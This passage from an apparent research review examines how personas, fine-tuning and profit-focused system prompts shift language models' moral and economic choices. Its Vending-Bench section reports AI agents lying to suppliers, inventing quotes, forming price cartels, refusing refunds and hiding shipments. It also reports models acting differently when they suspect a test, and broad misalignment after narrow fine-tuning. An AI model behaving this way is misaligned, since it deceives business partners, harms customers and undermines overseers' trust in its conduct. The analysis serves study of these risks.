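| Harm and care | 4.11 | 2.91 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.51 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 1.63 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 1.64 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 1.02 |

The statistician persona scored lower on all five measures, and concern about harm fell the most in absolute terms. This may reflect a skeptic's tendency to give any statement a lower rating rather than a particular coldness about harm, because the other four scores fell by nearly the same amount. The questionnaire also doesn't test whether a model would trade one life for several, and a model could rate harm as less important and still refuse to kill one person to save several. Costa and colleagues picked this persona as an illustration because its effect was large, so it isn't typical of analytical characters.

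The study distinguishes robustness, which is how little a model's ratings vary when the same persona answers the same question again, from susceptibility, which is how much they vary between personas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 33 times as robust as the least robust models, but its susceptibility was near the middle of the group. Consistent answers under one persona are therefore not evidence that a model will resist the influence of personas.

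### The unemotional character

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphized Alignment of Large Language Models and Its Impact on Moral Judgment*, came closest to testing an unemotional persona in sacrificial dilemmas. They used the six traits of the HEXACO personality model: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. For each trait, they told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 to play a character who was high or low in it. The models then answered 60 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person, as did 215 people.

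The low-emotionality character lacked anxiety, fear and sentimentality. It made GPT-4 choose the sacrifice more often than the high-emotionality character did, but made GPT-3.5 and ERNIE choose it less often. Even with the low-emotionality character, GPT-4 rejected most of the sacrifices. People low and high in emotionality didn't differ significantly in their choices. The dilemma experiment had no neutral condition, so the GPT-4 difference could mean that the low-emotionality character made it more willing to sacrifice or that the high-emotionality character made it less willing.

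Emotionality in HEXACO doesn't include anger. A quick temper belongs to low agreeableness, so a character low in emotionality could be fearless but still quick to anger. Saim and Jiang don't fill this gap either, because they gave emotions to the people in their stories, not to the model.

Other traits had much larger effects. All three models chose the sacrifice far more often when the character was greedy and lacked honesty, fairness, sincerity and modesty than when it had the opposite traits. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 went from usually rejecting the sacrifice to usually accepting it. Low agreeableness had a similar effect on the models, although disagreeable people were less willing than agreeable people to make the sacrifice.

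Li and colleagues call these choices "utilitarian", but a greedy, dishonest character has no obvious reason to value everyone's welfare equally. In half of the dilemmas, the sacrifice also saved the decision-maker, which gives a selfish character a reason to accept. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-3.5's approval under the dishonest persona was high and varied little across all 60 dilemmas. The model may have associated being a bad person with being willing to kill. Either way, the results fit Himmelreich's warning, taken from the philosopher Guy Kahane, that approval of sacrifice can accompany self-centered attitudes instead of impartial concern for others.

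A proper test of "Decide by logic alone" would therefore need versions of the footbridge case that vary how many people are killed and saved, one in which the victim consents, and one in which the decision-maker dies. A model that became a strict utilitarian would kill even for a small net gain in lives and, unlike a self-interested model, would sacrifice itself. If the prompt only made the model less averse to causing harm, it might push one man to save five but still refuse to kill four people to save five.

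### Groups of identical models

Models can also become more willing to sacrifice people without being given a rational persona. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate the moral acceptability of harmful actions from 1 to 7. Each model first answered alone. Two or three copies of it then discussed the same dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. The system prompt contained only a name.

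In dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, groups gave higher ratings than single models did. Pooled across models, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. Ratings rose for all six models, though for GPT-4.1 the rise was clear only in groups of three. In dilemmas where the harm is indirect, such as those that involve flipping a switch, ratings did not change significantly.

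Groups of people shift in the same direction, and one recent study attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. It is less clear why the models shift. On the Oxford scale, discussion significantly raised support for instrumental harm in five of the six models. Keshmirian and colleagues write that it also raised impartial beneficence overall, but their table lists falls for five models, and three of those falls were significant. The signs may be unreliable, because the paper describes some negative values elsewhere as increases. If the table at least uses one sign convention throughout, the two measures moved in opposite directions in groups of GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and QwQ, so those groups became more utilitarian on only one of them.

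This matters for any company that runs several agents together, because a prompt that seems harmless when one model answers alone could have a different effect after six rounds of discussion. None of the persona experiments above tested that.

### From a verdict to an action

All of these results are answers to short written stories, or vignettes. They predict an agent's conduct only if the model's actions would match its answers, and there are reasons to doubt that. GPT-4o mini called pushing the man permissible in 92% of answers, but when the user asked "Should I push?", it answered yes at most 7% of the time. If a model's moral judgment doesn't predict its advice about the same act, it is a poor guide to what the model would do if it could act itself.

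A chatbot can avoid a trolley problem by refusing to discuss it, but an agent that refuses to act lets the five people die. Engel and colleagues counted abstaining as not intervening. This suits predictions about agents, but it can make a cautious chatbot look committed to deontology.

Vignettes also remove most of the work of a real decision by stating exactly what will happen and offering only two options. If pushing the man would stop the trolley only with probability *p*, it would save 5*p* lives on average and kill one person, so even a strict utilitarian should refuse when *p* is below 20%. A model acting as an agent would have to estimate *p*, so it might refuse to push even if it approved of pushing in a vignette. It could also do more harm than its vignette answers suggest, by overestimating *p* or failing to notice that its plan would hurt anyone.

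People's choices also differ from their judgments. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people generally thought self-driving cars should minimize deaths but were less willing to buy one that wouldn't put its passengers first. A language model has no life of its own to protect, so a gap between its judgments and choices would have other causes, such as the wording of its task or the goal in its system prompt.

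None of these dilemma experiments gave a model tools and let it act. Researchers could start by putting the same model, with the same persona, in a simulated railway control room. The model would have to find the lever, call the function that moves it, and decide whether to look for another way to stop the train.

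## Fine-tuning a model into homo economicus

A persona prompt or a control vector changes a model's behavior only while someone applies it. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, which changes the weights themselves. Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o to act as *Homo economicus* and another as *Homo moralis*. They tested both copies on ethical questions and a pricing task that the training hadn't covered.

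### A model that cooperates too much

The researchers first tested ordinary GPT-4o in three games, each with six sets of payoffs and 50 repetitions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second player chooses after seeing the first player's move. In a simplified trust game, the investor either invests or doesn't, and the trustee either shares the proceeds or keeps them. In a simplified ultimatum game, the proposer offers either an equal split or a fixed unequal one. The human figures come from an earlier experiment in which Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger had 112 people play the same games.

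The last column shows GPT-4o with a persona prompt to "act as a purely self-interested participant" and earn as many points as possible for itself.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with selfish persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 30% | 97% | 66% |
| Second player cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 100% |
| Second player cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 34% |
| Investor invests | 44% | 97% | 92% |
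| Trustee shares | 33% | 95% | 97% |
| Proposer offers an equal split | 51% | 96% | 85% |
| Responder accepts an unequal split | 91% | 92% | 95% |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, although even the standard instructions told it to choose whatever it thought would maximize its points. This was clearest when it moved second and the first player had cooperated, because the points from each option were then fixed. Defecting would have earned it 5 to 45 more points, depending on the payoffs, but it still cooperated 98% of the time.

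With the selfish persona, GPT-4o cooperated less as first player but almost always repaid cooperation. It also cooperated more often after a defection, which only lost it points. Lu and colleagues conclude that simple persona prompts change surface behavior without instilling the logic behind it. However, they tried only one wording of each persona, and a one-sentence selfish goal had worked almost perfectly on GPT-4o in Horton and colleagues' dictator games.

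These games were harder because GPT-4o had to report all its decisions and its guesses about other players in a coded answer of at most 20 characters, which left no room to reason. Without any persona or extra training, the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in the same games and accepted every unequal split.

### Self-interest with a Kantian term

*Homo moralis*, which Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 2013, weighs its own expected payoff against what it would earn if the other player acted as it does:

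*U* = (1 − *k*) × (actual expected payoff) + *k* × (payoff if the other player acted the same way).

The weight *k* runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the player is *Homo economicus*, and at 1 it follows Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on principles that it could want everyone to follow. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) point out in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* that *k* describes a preference rather than a belief. Unlike Hofstadter's superrational players, *Homo moralis* doesn't expect others to choose as it does.

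Take the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and nothing, and suppose the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns $1.50 on average, and would earn $3 if the other player did the same. Defecting earns $3 on average, but would earn only $1 if the other player did the same. The two utilities are

*U*(cooperate) = 1.5(1 − *k*) + 3*k* = 1.5 + 1.5*k*

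*U*(defect) = 3(1 − *k*) + *k* = 3 − 2*k*.

If the player must pick a single move, cooperating is better once *k* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. More generally, if the other player cooperates with probability *r*, the threshold is (1 + *r*)/(3 + *r*). It rises from 1/3 when the other player is sure to defect to 1/2 when they are sure to cooperate, because a cooperative player is more profitable to exploit. Lu and colleagues trained their moral agent with *k* = 0.5, which in this game makes cooperating the better move against any player who might defect.

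### Four hundred worked examples

The researchers created the training data without human labelers:

1. They generated sets of four payoffs between 0 and 100 for the two-stage prisoner's dilemma.
2. They calculated the best strategy under each utility function. For this they assumed that other players cooperate 33% of the time when moving first, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection, which is what the human participants had guessed on average.
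3. They kept 400 examples for each agent. In 320 of them, the agent's best strategy differed from that of other types, such as an altruist or someone averse to inequality. They picked the other 80 at random.
4. They wrote each example as a dialogue, with a system prompt that stated the agent's goal, a description of the game, and an answer that included the full calculation.
5. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

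In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. As second player, *Homo economicus* always defects, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. As first player, it expects the second player to cooperate with probability 0.28 if it cooperates and 0.11 if it defects. It therefore cooperates, because it expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and only 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting.

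The training data didn't include the trust game or the ultimatum game, so those games test whether the agents learned a preference or just how to answer one kind of question. Some transfer was plausible, since *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) reports that training on textbook economics problems carried over to interactive games.

### What the agents learned

| Choice | Untuned GPT-4o | *Homo economicus* agent | *Homo moralis* agent |
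|---|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Second player cooperates after cooperation | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Second player cooperates after defection | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Investor invests | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trustee shares | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Proposer offers an equal split | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Responder accepts an unequal split | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The fine-tuned *Homo economicus* agent never cooperated as second player, a result the persona had failed to produce. Its other choices were less self-interested. As trustee, it shared more than half the time. As responder, it always accepted 40 points but never accepted 15, even though rejecting the offer left it with 10. Untuned o3-mini played much more like *Homo economicus* than the fine-tuned model did.

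The agent also made the generous opening move every time in all three games. Its equal offers made sense because it predicted that only about 41% of responders would accept an unequal split, although 91% of people did. But cooperating first in the prisoner's dilemma was a mistake given its predictions of how others would respond. Lu and colleagues suspect this came from the training set, which contained many cases where cooperating first was best. The correct second-player move in that set was always to defect. The agent may therefore have partly memorized a pattern of answers, especially since the generous opening move was coded "1" in both training and the tests.

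The trust game results deserve the least weight. The prompt printed in the study's appendix contradicts itself about which of the investor's moves gives the trustee a choice. Leaving out cues about the agent's identity also reduced the *Homo economicus* agent's rate of sharing from 55% to 9%, a large drop, although the researchers describe the effect of these cues as limited.

The moral agent responded sensibly to the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. It nearly always reciprocated cooperation, except under the one set of payoffs where mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points and exploitation earned the two players an average of 50. Under those payoffs, it cooperated only 32% of the time. In the ultimatum game, Lu and colleagues conclude that a Kantian player would offer the unequal split and accept any offer, but their agent always offered an equal split and rejected about half of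 the unequal offers.

The researchers summarized each agent's play by fitting a utility function that combines *k* with the Fehr-Schmidt weights on being behind and being ahead. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) uses a function of the same kind and notes that *Homo moralis* is the special case in which both inequality weights are zero. The *Homo economicus* agent's weight on being ahead was 0.22, down from 0.61 in untuned GPT-4o. This is close to the human estimate of 0.24, although the agent's training examples were based on a weight of zero. Its *k* rose from 0.05 to 0.17, when it should have fallen. The moral agent's *k* rose to 0.41, near its target of 0.5, but its weight on being ahead was still 0.44. Fine-tuning on 400 examples therefore moved GPT-4o only partly toward each type.

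### Choosing a self-driving car

Lu and colleagues next used questions from a 2016 study of self-driving cars. In one scenario, a car can stay on course and kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its single passenger. Untuned GPT-4o and both fine-tuned agents called swerving the more moral choice in all 200 of their answers, whether or not they were asked to imagine being the passenger. Between 74% and 79% of people agreed.

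The agents differed in how likely they said they were to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more lives, which they rated from 0 to 100. In this scenario, the agent is in the car with either a family member or a coworker, and 20 pedestrians are in the way. The human averages are approximate because Lu and colleagues read them from a graph.

| | With a family member | With a coworker |
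|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | 36.5 |
| Untuned GPT-4o | 66 | 71 |
| *Homo economicus* agent | 20 | 87.5 |
| *Homo moralis* agent | 66 | 67 |

The *Homo economicus* agent gave the principle of saving more lives a perfect score in both situations, but was much less willing to buy a car that followed it when a family member was at risk, with an average rating of 20. The standard deviation is as large as an average of 20 allows, so the agent must have answered 0 about four times in five and 100 the rest of the time.

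Lu and colleagues interpret the drop as self-interest responding to personal stakes. But the agent would die in either crash, so a purely self-interested buyer should dislike the car just as much when riding with a coworker as with a family member. Such a buyer should also want a car that always protects its passengers, yet the agent rated that car 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker. Its answers look more like special concern for family, which *Homo economicus* lacks and the training examples did not teach.

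The agents also only stated what they would do. Whether such answers predict behavior in realistic tasks may depend on the type of question. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) compared 54 models' survey answers and choices between lotteries with their advice on risky dilemmas that people had written. The survey answers predicted how risky the advice was, but the lottery choices didn't. The study was about risk rather than selfishness, but it is a reason to doubt that play in simple economic games predicts how an agent will handle ordinary requests.

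### Setting prices

In the pricing task, two copies of the same agent sold competing products for 300 rounds, with three runs under each prompt. Each unit cost $1 to make. Two firms that each maximized their own profit in a single round would each charge about $1.473. A monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.925 for each and earn roughly 50% more in total than the two firms combined.

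Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. The "collusive" prompt warned against actions that undermine profitability, while the "competitive" prompt encouraged riskier experiments and said that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Pair of agents | Collusive prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4o | $1.838 | $1.528 |
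| *Homo economicus* | $1.726 | $1.475 |
| *Homo moralis* | $1.639 | $1.436 |

Under the collusive prompt, untuned GPT-4o raised its price about 81% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 56% for the *Homo economicus* agents and 37% for the moral ones. Untuned GPT-4o was therefore the worst for customers, although it had treated its partner best in most of the games. Cooperation between competing sellers benefits them at the buyers' expense, so a high cooperation rate in a two-player game doesn't show that a model will treat outsiders well.

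The moral agents' low prices are harder to explain. A *Homo moralis* seller takes into account what it would earn if its rival charged the same price, and those earnings are highest at the monopoly price. Under the study's demand formula, two sellers with *k* = 0.5 would settle at about $1.71 in a single round, well above the price two *Homo economicus* sellers would charge. Lu and colleagues call the moral agents' below-competitive price consistent with Kantian preferences, but that would require the agents to care about customers, whose welfare the training formula leaves out. With only three runs per prompt, the difference could also come from a side effect of the training.

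### Does trained self-interest spread?

Other fine-tuning experiments give some reason to fear that training a model to be selfish would make it worse in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

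The *Homo economicus* agent got worse in only some respects. It exploited partners who had already cooperated, but it endorsed saving more lives as firmly as untuned GPT-4o did and colluded less. One possible reason is that its training examples stated the selfish goal openly. Betley and colleagues found no similar misalignment when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, and they suspect the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content alone. A model trained to maximize points in a game when told to may likewise be learning to follow an instruction rather than to be a selfish character. Lu and colleagues didn't ask their agents Betley's questions, so this explanation remains untested.

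They did run four standard safety and accuracy benchmarks. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.84. The fine-tuned model answered 96% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 92% for the original. It scored 97% on both parts of a test of social bias, the best of the models compared, and its accuracy on short factual questions hardly changed. In a January 2026 version of the study, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) suggest that alignment based on economic theory can improve safety.

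It is unclear from the benchmark results which of the two agents took the tests. If it was the moral agent, the results provide no evidence about training a model to be selfish. The study also had no comparison model fine-tuned on 400 unrelated examples, such as arithmetic problems with worked solutions, so practice in careful calculation might have produced the same gains.

Both agents also started from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless. Affonso warns that researchers who study only a few models can mistake one developer's training choices for a general property of language models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have shifted GPT-4o's behavior only within the narrow range its earlier training allowed. The same 400 examples could have a different effect on a model that starts out less cooperative or has had less safety training.

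## System prompts that tell agents to maximize

Most companies that want an agent to make money write that goal into a system prompt instead of fine-tuning a model, and they give the agent tools such as email and a bank account. In the games and dilemmas above, a model usually picked one option from a short list, but an agent running a business makes thousands of choices and has to generate the options itself, which can include dishonest ones that the prompt never mentions.

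### Persona, goal and license

"You are a rational agent" is a persona because it describes a character. "Make a profit" sets a goal by specifying which outcomes are better, and "Do whatever it takes" is a license, which concerns the means the model may use.

Among the plans it treats as allowed, an agent with a profit goal looks for the one with the highest expected bank balance. A license such as "whatever it takes" adds allowed plans, and a limit such as "never lie to a supplier" removes some. Adding plans can't lower the best available balance, so an agent that took "whatever it takes" literally would lie whenever a lie earned it an extra cent. The word "rational" doesn't specify the goal or which plans are allowed. If the prompt contains a goal but no license or limits, the model's training determines which plans are allowed.

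### A year in the vending business

*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation built by Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The model searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

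Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even reliable ones can go out of business. Customers write in to demand refunds. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

The system prompt casts the model as Charles Paxton, an autonomous agent working for a company called Vendings and Stuff. It makes profit the primary goal and adds, "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also quotes an instruction to "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" after one year. It calls this the model's single instruction, but the prompt that Andon Labs published is much longer. The published text doesn't call the agent rational or selfish, and the money belongs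 to the company.

### Better scores, varied conduct

The table covers models from 2026. Balances are averages of five or six solo runs, while much of the conduct comes from the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price cartels, deception, pressure on a rival's supply |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Much the same as Opus 4.6, including invented quotes |
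| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Price cartels, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Started cartels, lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Cartels in all six Arena games, invented quotes |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
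| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Opus 4.6 set a record in February, and its methods drew as much attention as its score. Opus 4.7 earned more and behaved similarly. It refunded none of the customers who complained of faulty items, whereas GPT-5.5 refunded all of them and still made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena. However, GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in some games.

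Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception or power-seeking by that model, but it did fix prices. In one game it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude, seemingly to avoid the consequences. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds, writing that integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

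Most of the failures the post lists for Opus 4.8 come from incompetence, although its subtitle, "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", might suggest that honesty reduced the model's profits. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, left its machine mostly empty, and kept its prices high after sales had stopped. Negotiation is the only item on the list where honesty may have reduced profits. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing quotes may have helped it do so.

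Fable 5 followed in June. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could control. In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pact that could pass as "market stabilization".

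In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

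Opus 5 combined misconduct with a high score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented quotes and broke 11 truces with other agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors. Over six Arena games, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds. According to TechFeed's account of the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, averaging about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000.

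By September the pattern had changed again. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still deceived suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had agreed with one supplier by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged those lower prices. It claimed, for example, that a can of Coke had cost $0.95 when it had cost about $1.20. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. The company counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose, so forgetfulness doesn't explain these cases.

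The models in the table that behaved worse did not consistently earn more. GPT-6 Astra has earned the most so far and never lied, while Opus 5.5 lied and earned less than Opus 5. A developer who forbids lying to suppliers may still give up some profit with a particular model.

### The shopkeeper that lost money

Anthropic's *Project Vend* looks like the natural contrast. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a small refrigerator and some baskets. The published excerpt of the model's prompt told it that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The excerpt doesn't give the model license to pursue profit by any means or state that only the balance counts.

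"Claudius", as the staff called the agent, was far from ruthless, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. After someone pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

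The milder prompt may not explain Claudius's milder conduct, because the sentence that assigns its task, "Your task is to generate profits from it", also appears in the Vending-Bench 2 prompt. The two setups differ in many other ways. Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7, an older and weaker model, its customers were real people who enjoyed talking it into things, and it had no rival machines to collude with. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Anthropic also reports that the business did much better in the project's second phase, after changes to the setup that included software for keeping track of customers. We can therefore infer little from Claudius's losses about how its prompt would affect a model from late 2026.

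### Does the prompt cause the conduct?

Let *c*(*M*, *P*) be how often model *M* misbehaves under prompt *P*. The Vending-Bench results compare models under the same prompt, so they estimate differences such as

*c*(Opus 5, *P*) − *c*(Opus 5.5, *P*).

The effect of the license is a different quantity, *c*(*M*, *P*) − *c*(*M*, *P*′), where *P*′ is the same prompt without "Do whatever it takes". Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its Arena games and Opus 5.5 in none, so the prompt alone doesn't produce cartels. It could still be necessary for them. Opus 5 might have refused to collude under *P*′, or it might have behaved the same.

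People disagree about how much the prompt excuses the model's behavior. Some argue that an honest person can bluff in a board game like Diplomacy, where all the players have agreed to deception, and that a model told that only its balance counts might think the benchmark is that sort of game. Others reply that the model is never told that lying is part of the game, and that a human manager whose employer said "do whatever it takes" would not normally take it as permission to cheat suppliers. They consider a vague instruction a fair test of a model's own standards because employers do talk that way.

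Knowing that the business is simulated can also change how a model behaves. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The same knowledge can make a model timid. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recalled details of the benchmark from the paper describing it. Fable 5.2 suspected that supplier bankruptcies were traps and complaints were test questions, so it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. A model may cheat more than it would in a real shop because it thinks nobody is real, or less because it thinks an examiner is watching, and its benchmark score doesn't show which effect was stronger.

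Real businesses avoid this problem, and agents have begun to run them. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how that experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models invent their own businesses and compete for real profit. Most of the shops shown on its page have lost money, including one for funeral programs that was down $503 after two sales. The shops have had so few customers that there is little conduct to study yet.

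### Tests that change only the wording

The cleanest evidence about business prompts comes from pricing. In the pricing task that Lu and colleagues ran, untuned GPT-4o raised its price about 81% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level under one prompt. Under the other, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, it went only about 12% of the way:

(1.528 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) ≈ 0.12.

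Each prompt was run only three times, but the gap is large, and neither wording mentioned collusion. The design follows earlier work by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, who found that seemingly innocuous phrases in the instructions changed how far pricing agents raised prices above the competitive level. A prompt can therefore hurt customers even if it contains no instruction or permission to do anything improper. A remark about how sales respond to price may affect an agent's behavior more than a paragraph about its character.

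An explicit limit can also help. TechRepublic reports that in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests how models treat AI agents they supervise, a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested. That setting is narrower than running a shop, and the reduction does not show that the instruction prevents coercion entirely.

Nobody seems to have published the corresponding experiment for Vending-Bench, which would run one model under the full prompt, the prompt without the license, the prompt without "judged solely", and the full prompt plus a ban on lying and price-fixing. If the license is responsible, removing it should reduce lies and cartels even when the profit goal stays. If the profit goal is enough, only the ban should make much difference.

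### Traits that drift during play

A system prompt's influence may also weaken over a long run. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026) measured how models' answers to personality questions changed after the models played social dilemmas. The study included more than 3,500 games with four models. In each game, three agents played five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game, talking before each decision.

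Each agent had one of three system prompts, all of which began "You are a competitive game player". The default prompt added only that the agent should read the instructions and follow the required format. The benevolent prompt told the agent to try to win but also to value cooperation, honesty and other players' well-being. The malicious prompt told it to "win by any means necessary", to place no value on cooperation or others' well-being, and to lie if necessary.

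Before and after each game, the default agent answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate people. The table shows how many percentage points its Machiavellianism score rose or fell.

| Model | All three players default | One default, one benevolent, one malicious | Same mix, system prompt repeated | Same mix, prompt repeated with the model's own traits |
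|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

In Chang and colleagues' study, DeepSeek and Llama became more antisocial after play, and malicious players made this worse. They draw this conclusion about models in general, but Qwen's scores on antisocial traits mostly fell without any intervention, and gpt-oss-120b hardly changed on most of them.

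Repeating the system prompt before every turn usually made the drift worse, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the prompt leaves out much of what makes the model cooperative. A more mundane possibility is that the repeated text kept reminding the agent that it was a competitive game player. Repeating a prompt that contained limits might have the opposite effect, but the researchers didn't test this.

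The remedy that worked was adding statements the model had agreed with before the game. For each trait on which a model had scored above 85%, the researchers took statements from the questionnaire, such as one about treating people with kindness and respect, and told the model that it adhered to them. In 33 of 40 comparisons, this worked better than repeating the prompt alone. In three of the four models, agents with these reminders also won more often than agents with only the repeated prompt.

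Some of the improvement may be circular, because the reminders came from the same question sets that measured the traits. A model that has just read that it values kindness will probably say so when asked about kindness. The trait scores also come from the agents' descriptions of themselves, so they don't measure whether the agents lied or defected less.

The study also offers a hint about the effect of licenses, such as permission to lie. Before any game, DeepSeek's default and benevolent agents had similar trait profiles. Asking the model to be good changed little because it already described itself that way. The malicious agent, which was permitted to lie and ordered to disregard others, had a very different profile.

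### What people expect from an agent acting for someone else

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* suggests that people won't forgive a machine for driving a hard bargain. In its first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate every way of splitting £10 in the dictator game was. For half of them, the dictator was a person, and for the rest, a person had handed the decision to a language model. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one, so the ratings reflect what people think others consider appropriate.

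Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But on a scale from −1 to 1, people rated the model's choice lower for every split that gave the recipient £7 or less. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4, at 0.21, and almost as large for the equal split, at 0.20. Stinginess can't explain a lower rating for an equal split, so part of the gap seems to be dislike of delegating the decision at all.

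In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. Overall, they thought it more acceptable to reject an offer from a model than the same offer from a person. This difference came from offers of more than half the money, which people may have found suspicious. Rejecting a low offer was about equally acceptable either way. People also had no significant objection to a model rejecting offers on someone's behalf.

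An agent can therefore turn down a bad deal for its client without breaking a norm. If it makes a selfish offer, the client shouldn't expect people to judge the offer more kindly because a machine made it.

### Writing the prompt

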